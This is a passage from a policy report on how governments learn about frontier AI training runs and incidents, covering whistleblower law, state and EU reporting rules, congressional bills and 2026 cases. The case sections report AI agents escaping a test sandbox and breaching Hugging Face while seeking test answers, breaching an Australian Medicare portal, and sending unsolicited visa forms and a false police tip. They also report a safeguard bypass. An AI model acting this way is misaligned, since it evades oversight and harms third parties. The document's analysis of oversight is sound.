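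Employees with security clearances make these conversations easier. They can receive classified warnings about hackers targeting their company and discuss test results that involve secrets. But a clearance does not require them to share their employer's secrets with the government. Informal ties may also help. Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, but his duty as a board member is to the company.

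A government customer can use a contract to require companies to disclose information. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The department could require suppliers to describe their security and report breaches that affect its data. Such terms usually concern the product the government buys, so they would rarely cover an experimental model that the company has no plans to sell.

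Threat-sharing covers even less. According to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026), Trump's June 2026 order created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA coordinate. If a developer suddenly submitted hundreds of serious flaws, officials could guess that it had a powerful new model, but they would not know the model's size, its release date or who was using it.

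Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck told SecureWorld that existing national security laws offer "no obvious basis for compelled model submission". That seems right for the models themselves, but the government can probably still use the Defense Production Act to require companies to answer questions about them.

### Employees who speak up

Employees know things that satellite images and invoices cannot show. They are especially useful sources on how companies use their models internally and on what has gone wrong, the two subjects that the 2023 order did not require companies to report.

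Legal protection for company insiders is patchy. Securities rules protect reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and forbid agreements that stop employees from making them. A 2016 federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Much of what worries AI researchers is legal. Hiding a large training run from BIS would have been a violation under the quarterly system, but no federal rule now requires such a report, so an employee who reveals a secret run has less legal protection.

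California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they reasonably believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general or federal authorities, and large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel. An engineer who runs the computing cluster but has no safety role might not be protected. In the European Union, the general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

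The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees across the United States who report security weaknesses that could let foreigners steal AI technology, or failures to respond to substantial dangers, even if no one has broken a law. Of the changes to whistleblower law discussed here, this one would do the most to help officials learn how companies protect their model weights.

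Employees have already disclosed some important information. In July 2024, the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of its technology. The company had told staff and its board but not the FBI, because it did not consider the hacker a threat to national security. The public therefore learned of the break-in more than a year after it happened. Also in July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's employment agreements discouraged staff from going to regulators. In November 2026, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios about internal models that were hard to control.

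Insiders' accounts can be hard to check. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the approval of a joint safety board. Microsoft first denied using the model in those tests, then confirmed it after the *New York Times* published the claim. Without a second source or a document, officials would have had to choose between a former employee's memory and a company's denial. An insider may also see only part of a project, have a grievance, or own shares in a rival.

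The larger problem is timing, because staff speak up when something disturbs them and they can bear the consequences. Their silence therefore does not mean that all is well. A tip is most useful to an official who can follow it with a question the company must answer. BIS had the power to require answers in 2024 and still has it, but it no longer has a programme for using that power on frontier developers.

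### When an intelligence agency is the main reader

The NSA now sets the government's secret benchmark for frontier models, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Information about commercial AI is therefore moving towards agencies that normally work in secret.

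The NSA employs far more experts in hacking and codebreaking than CAISI does, and it has the secure storage that BIS was still looking for in 2024. It can also compare a developer's account of an attack with what it knows about the attackers. But expertise in computer security does not necessarily extend to deception by AI models or to biology. Rajeev Gupta, a co-founder of the cyber insurer Cowbell, told SecureWorld that it was unclear which agency had the skills and staff to evaluate these models at the pace AI was advancing.

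Civilian regulators would probably see less if the government relied on intelligence agencies instead of mandatory reporting. To read about a model used in medical software or the power grid, the official who oversees that field might need a clearance and a reason the agency accepted. In Congress, the intelligence committees have the best access to classified programmes, but other committees write much of the law on technology and commerce. The public can request records, but a 1959 law lets the NSA withhold information about its activities. BIS's training reports would also have been confidential, but BIS had to publish its proposed questions and accept comments on them, while an intelligence agency can change what it collects without announcing it.

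The NSA uses software flaws to spy on foreign targets. If a developer shows it a model that finds such flaws, the agency has reason both to get them fixed and to keep some for its own use. A government review process weighs these interests, mostly in secret.

Outsiders can check very little of this. They can read the laws and CAISI's published evaluations, and they can sometimes confirm a leak. They do not know how much the agencies understood about any Chinese model before its release, what American developers tell the NSA in private, or how many employees have gone to officials without going to the press. They therefore cannot verify whether intelligence has made up for the lost training reports.

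## Reporting laws in US states and the European Union, and bills in Congress

The European Union has required developers to notify it of large models since August 2025, and California has required them to report serious incidents to the state since January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027. The table compares three of these laws with the federal quarterly reporting system, which BIS proposed in 2024 but never put into force.

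| | Federal quarterly system | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A training run above 10^26 operations or a large cluster, under way or planned within six months | A model above 10^26 operations; some duties only for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | A frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | A model above 10^25 operations, or one the European Commission designates |
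| What developers report | Training plans, protection of weights, test results | Safety framework, model reports, incidents, summaries of risks from internal use | Safety framework, incidents | That a model meets the threshold; serious incidents |
| When | Every quarter, with detailed answers 30 days after BIS asks | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Incidents within 72 hours | Notice within two weeks; incidents without undue delay |
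| To whom | BIS | The state's emergency office; the public for frameworks and model reports | State officials; the public for frameworks | The Commission's AI Office; also national authorities for incidents |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000, or a year in prison | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Must a developer report a training run before it ends? | Usually | No | No | Usually |

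### California's first year

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the 2023 order. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework and review it every year. The framework must describe how they protect the weights of unreleased models, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must publish a report on what the model can do.

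In these documents, developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but the law sets no particular standard. The California Assembly analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The leading developers already published much of this voluntarily. The main change is that California can now penalise a large company for breaking its published commitments.

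Two confidential reports give the state information that the public does not get. The first is a summary of any assessment the developer has made of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. California goes further here than the federal government did, since BIS had not planned to ask about internal use. The text quoted on Cal OES's reporting page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, requires a summary every three months but lets the developer choose "another reasonable schedule" instead. A summary of risks also need not reveal when employees started using a model or how many of them have access to it.

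The second is the incident report, which goes to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES). Under the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the form covers the incident's date, why it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. That is enough to alert an official, who would then need to ask the developer for details.

SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. A theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to a death or an injury. If foreign spies copied a developer's best model, the law would probably not require the developer to tell anyone. Deception by a model to escape its developer's controls can count even if nobody is injured, but not if it happens in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. Because of these limits, OpenAI did not have to report to California when its models broke into Hugging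 Face during an evaluation in July 2026, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that it was still a strong law and that the aim had been a bill Newsom would sign. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's tougher SB 1047 a year earlier. Wiener's defence is reasonable, since a broader definition of an incident might have kept the bill from becoming law. But it means that what developers have to report may have been determined by politics rather than by a judgement about which incidents matter most.

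In *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Ziosi and colleagues use the title phrase to describe the approach of California's law: companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. They wrote that, after a year, California still needed to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. These are large gaps in a law whose purpose is to produce evidence. Ziosi and colleagues nevertheless consider the law a critical first step, and it has already served as a model for New York and Illinois.

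*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that California had no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quoted Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough". The criticism about verification also applies to BIS's quarterly system, which had no routine inspections either.

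It is not clear how many incidents have been reported so far. From January 2027, OES must report anonymised totals to the legislature and governor each year. A low total will be hard to interpret, because it could mean that little went wrong or that most of what went wrong did not meet the definition. CNAS (2026) also warned in July that developers may not report incidents even when they notice them.

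### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act deliberately follows California's law. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that it "harmonizes directly with existing rules" instead of adding to a patchwork of laws. Developers can therefore reuse most of their paperwork, but New York will learn little about training that California does not already know.

New York's law improves on California's mainly by requiring faster reports. Large developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, so New York could learn of it 12 days before California's deadline. They also have to register with the state, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Registration gives officials a list of the large developers, but not of their training runs. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that New York, unlike California,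 did not include protections for whistleblowers.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require large developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Lawmakers in California and New York had considered mandatory outside checks but removed them. CSIS reports that the New York provision met fierce opposition. California only requires developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

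An auditor can compare a company's safety framework with what its staff do. But the first Illinois audits are more than a year away, and an annual audit may come too late to reveal much about a model that took three months to train. The White House's Super Intelligence Force may bring about audits sooner. It has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

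State governments will also learn almost nothing about hardware. SB 1047 would have placed duties on companies that supply computing power, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to developers. CSIS compared six state bills and found that those with heavier requirements repeatedly failed, while those close to existing industry practice passed. A state is therefore unlikely to bring back the training reports on its own.

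The state laws may not last either. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. If those efforts succeeded before Congress passed its own law, the federal government would have removed another source of information without replacing it.

### The European notice

The EU still requires the kind of notice that the United States abandoned. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", meaning that it could seriously affect public health, safety or society across the EU.

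1. The developer adds up the operations used to improve the model before release. The total includes the main run, later training and any synthetic data made for the purpose.
2. Within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that the model will pass it, the developer notifies the European Commission.
3. The developer supplies the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. It can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.
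4. If the Commission rejects that argument, or the developer makes none, the developer has to test the model, manage its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

The second step makes the notice useful as a warning. According to the Act's introductory text, developers allocate computing power in advance and so can know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission therefore tells developers to estimate the total before the main run begins.

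A developer that decides on 16 April to start a two-month run on 1 May would have to notify the Commission by 30 April. BIS's proposed system would have let the developer wait until 15 July.

If a developer claims that its plans were too uncertain for it to know in advance, the low threshold still limits how long it can wait. A run of 10^26 operations on 24,000 H100s takes about four months at 40 per cent of their peak speed, but passes 10^25 after only 12 days. The notice would be due two weeks later, on about day 26, with roughly three months of training left. The delay would matter more for a run that ended just above 10^25, because the developer could finish it before the notice was due.

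The EU rules also handle efficient training better. Their threshold of 10^25 probably covers some of the 2026 Claude models that fell below 10^26, although Anthropic has not published exact figures for them. The Commission can also designate a smaller model based on criteria such as its abilities and number of users. CSIS concludes that the EU rules cover more models and a wider set of harms than any American state law. But officials have to know about a smaller model before they can designate it, so this power won't alert them to one that a developer hasn't disclosed.

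The notice only has to show that the model passes the threshold. It doesn't have to include where the chips are or when the developer plans to release the model. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, can ask for more. Developers must keep technical documents that include the number of operations and the training time, and provide them on request. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion.

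The EU's rules for reporting stolen model weights are stricter than California's. A voluntary code of practice, which most leading American developers have signed, gives a company two to 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm. For a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, the limit is five days, even if nobody is hurt. Meta refused to sign the code, so it isn't bound by these deadlines, but it must still report serious incidents under the Act.

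The Act is less clear about models used only inside the company that developed them. Its introductory text says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but the Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A developer that kept its best model for its own researchers could argue that it did not have to report it. The argument is weaker if the developer intends to release the model later, as developers usually do.

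It is unclear how many models developers have reported to the AI Office or what it has done with the information. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025. Many of those came out before the duty applied, but the pace of releases since then suggests that the AI Office should have received dozens of notices if developers are complying. The AI Office could not fine anyone during the first year. The EU's experience shows that a government can write a workable early-notice rule for the same companies that BIS wanted to question. It does not yet show that officials do anything useful with the notices, which was also the main uncertainty about BIS's survey.

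The value of the American reports is unproven, which is a reasonable objection to collecting them, but finding out whether they are useful would now take less work. Developers that sell in Europe already have to estimate how many operations they use in training and track when a model will pass the threshold, so sending a similar notice to BIS would add little. The risk of theft would grow, since a second government would hold the same secrets.

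### Whether the reports reach Washington

Federal officials can read the published frameworks and model reports like anyone else, but the confidential reports are harder to get. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to the official digest of *SB 53*. OES can share them with the legislature and governor, possibly with parts removed (CalMatters, 2025). The state may also send them to the federal government but does not have to. State officials must first consider the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety.

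This arrangement might work well in an emergency, when state officials would want federal help. It is less reliable for the routine summaries of internal use, because federal officials have no right to receive them regularly. Those summaries would be most useful if someone in the federal government read every company's and noticed changes over time.

The EU can share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed agreements to protect it, but nothing obliges the Commission to do so. The Commission may therefore receive early notice of an American company's training run in Texas while the US government receives none.

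Reading the reports also takes expertise that few governments have. California receives them through its Cybersecurity Integration Center, which is probably well prepared to deal with stolen passwords and hacked servers but may be less prepared for a model that deceives its developer. Encouragingly, Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie report on SB 53, now works at OES. Another of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, so the state has to compete for experts with the companies it oversees.

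New York is setting up an oversight office for AI developers within its Department of Financial Services. Banks and insurers already report cyberattacks to the department within 72 hours, so it knows how to handle confidential notices on a short deadline, but it will need to hire people who understand frontier models. If three states examine the same few developers separately, they could easily duplicate each other's work without any of them developing much expertise.

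### The FRONTIER Act

Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills to regulate frontier AI that were before Congress or in draft on 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The oldest of these bills is the FRONTIER Act, which began in June as part of a much larger draft called the Great American AI Act. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called that draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from groups representing industry, civil society and labour. The draft included a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026),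 in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful overall because of that ban.

According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the draft's part about frontier models as a separate bill on 23 July, with four more sponsors from both parties. The bill came seven weeks after the draft, which the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* described as fast for Congress on any subject. Trahan has since revised the bill and dropped the override of state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

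The July version would have given the government much of what BIS wanted, though not the training reports. It would have applied once a developer started training a model with more than 10^26 operations, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counted later stages such as reinforcement learning towards that total. This would have closed the loophole in BIS's rule for developers that split their training into several runs. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers would have had to register with a new under secretary of commerce, publish a safety framework, have it audited every year, and report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use.

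Those duties would have answered most of the seven questions at least in part. The register would have shown who the large developers were. The frameworks and audits would have covered how they protected model weights, and the reports published with each release would have covered what the models could do. The definition of an incident was much better than California's, because it included any theft of weights and any loss of control, even if no one was hurt. But the summary includes no duty to report a planned run, the chips it would use or the date the model would be ready, so a registered company could have started its next run without telling the regulator.

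The bill's thresholds had two weaknesses. The under secretary would have reviewed the threshold of 10^26 operations at least every two years but could only have raised it, and so could not have lowered it to account for more efficient training methods. The bill also defined a large developer as one with both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, so a start-up with no revenue would not have qualified even if it had spent $10 billion on AI.

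The largest developers would also have had to hire independent verification organisations, private bodies licensed by the government, and give them access to unredacted records at any time. Such an organisation could learn exactly when the next model was due. But the summary describes it referring matters to the government only after it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, which would be too late to give advance notice of a training run.

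Supporters can argue that this approach leaves technical decisions to people who understand the models and keeps the government's emergency powers narrow. Under the July version, a first order to halt a model would have expired after 45 days, and officials would have had to justify it at a hearing if the developer asked for one. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Congress to go further, with binding safety standards set by "the government, not AI companies" and compulsory independent audits. The revised FRONTIER Act still contains no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues.

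### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would evaluate the models. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had already argued for independent monitors inside AI companies who could evaluate and report risks.

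The bill would give the government good information about what a model can do, because a company that wants to sell the model cannot refuse an evaluation. An application for approval would also show that a model was nearly ready, but it would arrive after training, so officials would get less notice than from a report of a planned run. If approval is required only before release, a developer could use a model internally indefinitely without applying.

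Hashim and colleagues point out that licensing would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. This is probably the best argument for the bill to make to companies, which already face informal pressure over when they release models. A law could at least set out who decides and on what grounds. But a slow or politically minded official could hold up a harmless product, and licensing, like the informal pressure, could encourage developers to keep their strongest models internal.

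### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, released on 2 December according to Targeted News Service. Its sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, making it the only one of the three bills with support from both parties. It would have government evaluators work inside the companies and test models before internal use or release. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the bills.

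On-site evaluators could learn more than any training report contained. They would know when employees were about to start using a model, and would probably hear about the next training run from the people planning it. How much of this reached the rest of government would depend on what the evaluators were allowed to pass on. The draft would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow or how much goes into developing them. Officials could not enforce a limit on computing power without knowing how much each company planned to use, so this provision could bring back something close to the training reports.

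*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs as arguing that "no industry gets to police itself". Maloy, more mildly, says that companies should show they have done the necessary work before a system is widely used. The bill's outline also includes mandatory incident reports and penalties for violations.

The choice between public and private evaluators is partly practical. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a similar plan from OpenAI, argues that with only about five frontier developers, government evaluators could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. It also warns that the effectiveness of compulsory federal testing is limited by CAISI's capacity to keep up with every release. To place a capable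 team in every company, the government would have to hire many experts. Staff who spend years inside a developer may also adopt its views or take a job there.

The delay before the draft takes effect is a bigger problem. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the draft's provisions would take effect only after 18 months. In that time, a developer could complete at least four training runs of the usual length, one after another.

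Congress had not passed any of these bills by early December. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. Democrats take control of Congress that month, which may help bills sponsored mainly by Democrats, but Trump would still have to sign them or Congress would have to override his veto.

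### Disclosing how AI develops AI

ARI also has a narrower plan, under which developers would disclose how they use AI internally to develop AI. This would help officials judge whether a company's research was speeding up because its models were doing more of the work. Ziosi and colleagues likewise name the full automation of AI research as a challenge California has yet to address.

The case for such disclosure is strong because few of the other sources reveal anything about the subject. A satellite image of a data centre looks the same whether people or models design the experiments run there. Testers can measure how well a model does research tasks, but not how much research a company has handed over to it. Anthropic is unusually open, but even its public risk report left out its central estimate of the speed-up from AI.

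Developers would object that rivals could copy their methods, the same objection Anthropic raised when it removed evidence from METR's study. Confidential reports to the government would avoid most of that problem.

Measurement is harder to solve. A company can count the share of its code that AI writes, but a high share does not mean that AI chooses which experiments to run. Companies would also calculate a speed-up in different ways unless the government set a common method. The government might do better to start by requiring companies to report facts that are easy to check, such as the date each model became available to employees, how much computing power it uses for research, and whether a person has to approve its experiments. Officials could compare these from one quarter to the next. They would still need a separate notice to learn of a training run before it began.

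## Cases from 2026: when governments found out, and from whom

In 2026, governments learned of an AI model that was unusually good at hacking, of three incidents in which AI agents interfered with other people's computer systems, and of new weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. These five cases help show how much the missing training reports mattered. This section compares what happened with what would have happened if BIS's quarterly reporting system had come into force as proposed and companies had complied with it.

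### Mythos, Fable and the June export order

The model Anthropic announced in April was called Claude Mythos Preview, according to its system card. Some later accounts, including one by the law firm HSF Kramer, mistakenly call it Mythos 5, the name of a newer model. Anthropic released that model in June in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block risky work in areas such as biology and hacking. Mythos 5 is for a few trusted partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted.

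- **April:** Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to the US government and a few dozen security and technology companies, and withholds it from the public.
- **14 April:** CAISI is testing the model's hacking ability despite Trump's ban on working with Anthropic, according to a Politico story relayed in Reuters' *Federal agencies skirt Trump’s Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (2026). Staff of at least three congressional committees have held or requested briefings.
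- **9 June:** Anthropic releases Fable 5 after testing it with the government, as the Miami Herald reported.
- **12 June:** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick bars foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States.
- **26 June:** The government lets a limited set of vetted users have Mythos 5.
- **30 June:** The Commerce Department lifts the restrictions.

Mythos Preview is the model that a training report would most likely have revealed early enough to be useful. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of hacking ability and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend. Neither Reuters nor HSF Kramer says when Anthropic first told officials that the model existed.

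Anthropic would have had to report the training run only if it was above the size threshold. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were below it, but a reply to backslashN suggests that Mythos may have been an exception. If it was, and if the main run took three months and later training and tests took another two, the run would have started in about November 2025. Anthropic would have had to notify BIS by 15 October, and BIS could have had detailed answers by mid-November, five months before the news that CAISI was testing the model.

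Those answers would have covered the planned run and the security around it, but not how well the model could hack, because the model did not exist yet. Its hacking ability might not have been predictable from the number of operations either, since Anthropic credited the model's progress to research advances it kept secret. The February answers would probably have come too early to include tests of the finished model, and the next set would not have been due until mid-May. CAISI therefore learned about the model's hacking ability at least a month sooner by testing it than BIS would have from a quarterly report.

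A report would mainly have given the government time to prepare. In June an administration official told Axios that Anthropic's new model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defences, which might take a few more weeks. Five months' extra warning of Mythos Preview could have helped with that. But officials had already known about Mythos Preview for two months and were still not ready, so it is unclear how well they would have used the extra time.

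The June order differs because the government had already examined the model. Agencies within the same department had tested Fable 5 and approved it for launch days earlier, according to people quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Then another company, which Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) identifies as Amazon, told officials it had found a way around the safeguards. An official told Axios that the company had got past the safeguards on Mythos, while HSF Kramer refers to Fable. Fable seems more likely, since Anthropic had already lifted the relevant safeguards on Mythos 5.

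The administration asked Anthropic to pause the release and, when that failed, gave it 90 minutes to comply with the export order. Anthropic could not tell which users were American, so it switched the models off worldwide. It argued that rival models could do the same things. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* thought Anthropic had not taken the government's request seriously enough. A training report could not have settled the dispute, because it would not have covered a weakness that Amazon found after the release.

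In April, an outside tip also led Anthropic to discover a lapse in its own security. A few contractors had obtained a digital key to models they were not supposed to use, including Mythos Preview, as The Next Web describes. Their access route had been open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was exposed for about two of them. Anthropic closed the route the same day and described the incident in its August risk report. BIS planned to ask how companies protected model weights, but nobody took the weights, so Anthropic could probably have answered truthfully without mentioning the contractors.

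### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a hacking test. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, which did most of the damage.

- **7 May and 11 June:** OpenAI starts training runs for two experimental models, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.
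- **Late May:** A team inside OpenAI sees agents reaching the internet when they are not allowed to.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raises an alarm about the agents, but staff decide not to stop the test.
- **11 to 13 July:** The agents break into Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces the attack and says it has told law enforcement. It does not yet know who is responsible.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announces that its models did it.
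- **23 July:** A White House official says that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has had a briefing, according to Rozen (2026), in *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*.

Hugging Face, the victim, told the authorities first. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* confirms that Hugging Face had reported the attack by 16 July. It had contacted the FBI before OpenAI got in touch, according to a Reuters investigation relayed in Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. Two of Reuters' sources said OpenAI recognised its own agent on 16 July, after reading Hugging Face's announcement. According to Willison's summary of OpenAI's account, this happened on 20 July. OpenAI (2026) does not say in its public statement when it told the government.

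Congress seems to have relied on the news. On 31 July the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, in a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). The letter cites OpenAI's website and press reports.

BIS might have learned of the two experimental models by mid-May if OpenAI had planned both runs before 15 April and both were above the threshold. If OpenAI had planned them later, its next notice would have been due on 15 July, two days after the break-in ended. Either report would have described the training runs but not what the agents were doing.

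A report might even have reassured officials. OpenAI described the test environment as "highly isolated" after the agents had escaped from it, and would presumably have described it similarly to BIS beforehand. The useful evidence was what staff saw in late May and on 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Under a duty to report near misses, OpenAI could have warned the government roughly six weeks before the attack, if someone there had recognised the signs as a near miss.

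Training reports would have been better at revealing the research model itself. OpenAI called the model an internal prototype that it never meant to release, so government testers might never have seen it under Executive Order 14409. If the training run was large enough, the quarterly system would have required OpenAI to tell BIS about the model.

A planned training run also became public only because of the breach. In a letter to Anthropic on 2 September, the congressman Greg Casar (2026) noted that OpenAI had held back its largest planned frontier run while it checked its safeguards. BIS had wanted quarterly reports of such plans.

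### The Australian Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

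An American training report would have been of little use to Australia. It would have gone to BIS, which had no duty to pass it on, and the standard questions did not cover what a company's agents did to other people's systems. The US government could have known by mid-August if BIS had added such a question and OpenAI had discovered the breach by then, but Australia would still have depended on an American official deciding to tell it.

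By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). OpenAI therefore often disclosed incidents several months after they happened.

### Visa applications and a murder tip

An Anthropic test model submitted one visa application to the State Department in May and 19 more in August through the public form on its website. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the applications in late September and told the department on 8 October. The department had not processed any of them, and the model had not broken into the department's systems.

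On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The Philadelphia police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam.

Officials criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the false tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The full delay was 81 days. If Anthropic found this incident in late September too, nobody at the company knew about it for most of that time, and Anthropic then took about one or two weeks to tell those affected. A stricter reporting deadline would have shortened only those one or two weeks. To shorten the rest, the company would have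 had to search its records sooner.

A training report would not have helped in either case. Haiku is Anthropic's smallest line of models, so Haiku 4.5 is unlikely to have come near the threshold. Even a full account of how Anthropic trained the visa model would not have covered the forms the model filled in afterwards.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the companies said they had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they saw no immediate threat to the public.

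The US government knew of the discoveries by 2 December, when the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer encryption. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026) links this advice to the discoveries. American officials also briefed their British counterparts, who confirmed that the findings were new and valid.

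This is the only one of the five cases in which voluntary notice clearly worked. The companies had good reason to cooperate because they rely on encryption themselves, and both brought forward their own switch to the newer standards. They also had little to lose by telling the government, because the discovery, unlike an escaped agent, did not reflect badly on their safeguards.

Quarterly reports would have been a poor way to pass on such a discovery. A weakness found in late November might not have reached BIS until February. BIS had also not shown that it could store such a secret safely. Officials could at most have learned from a training report that powerful new models were on the way, which might have prompted them to test the models' mathematical abilities.

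### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced his Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and gave it 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Jay Clayton chairs it, and the other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

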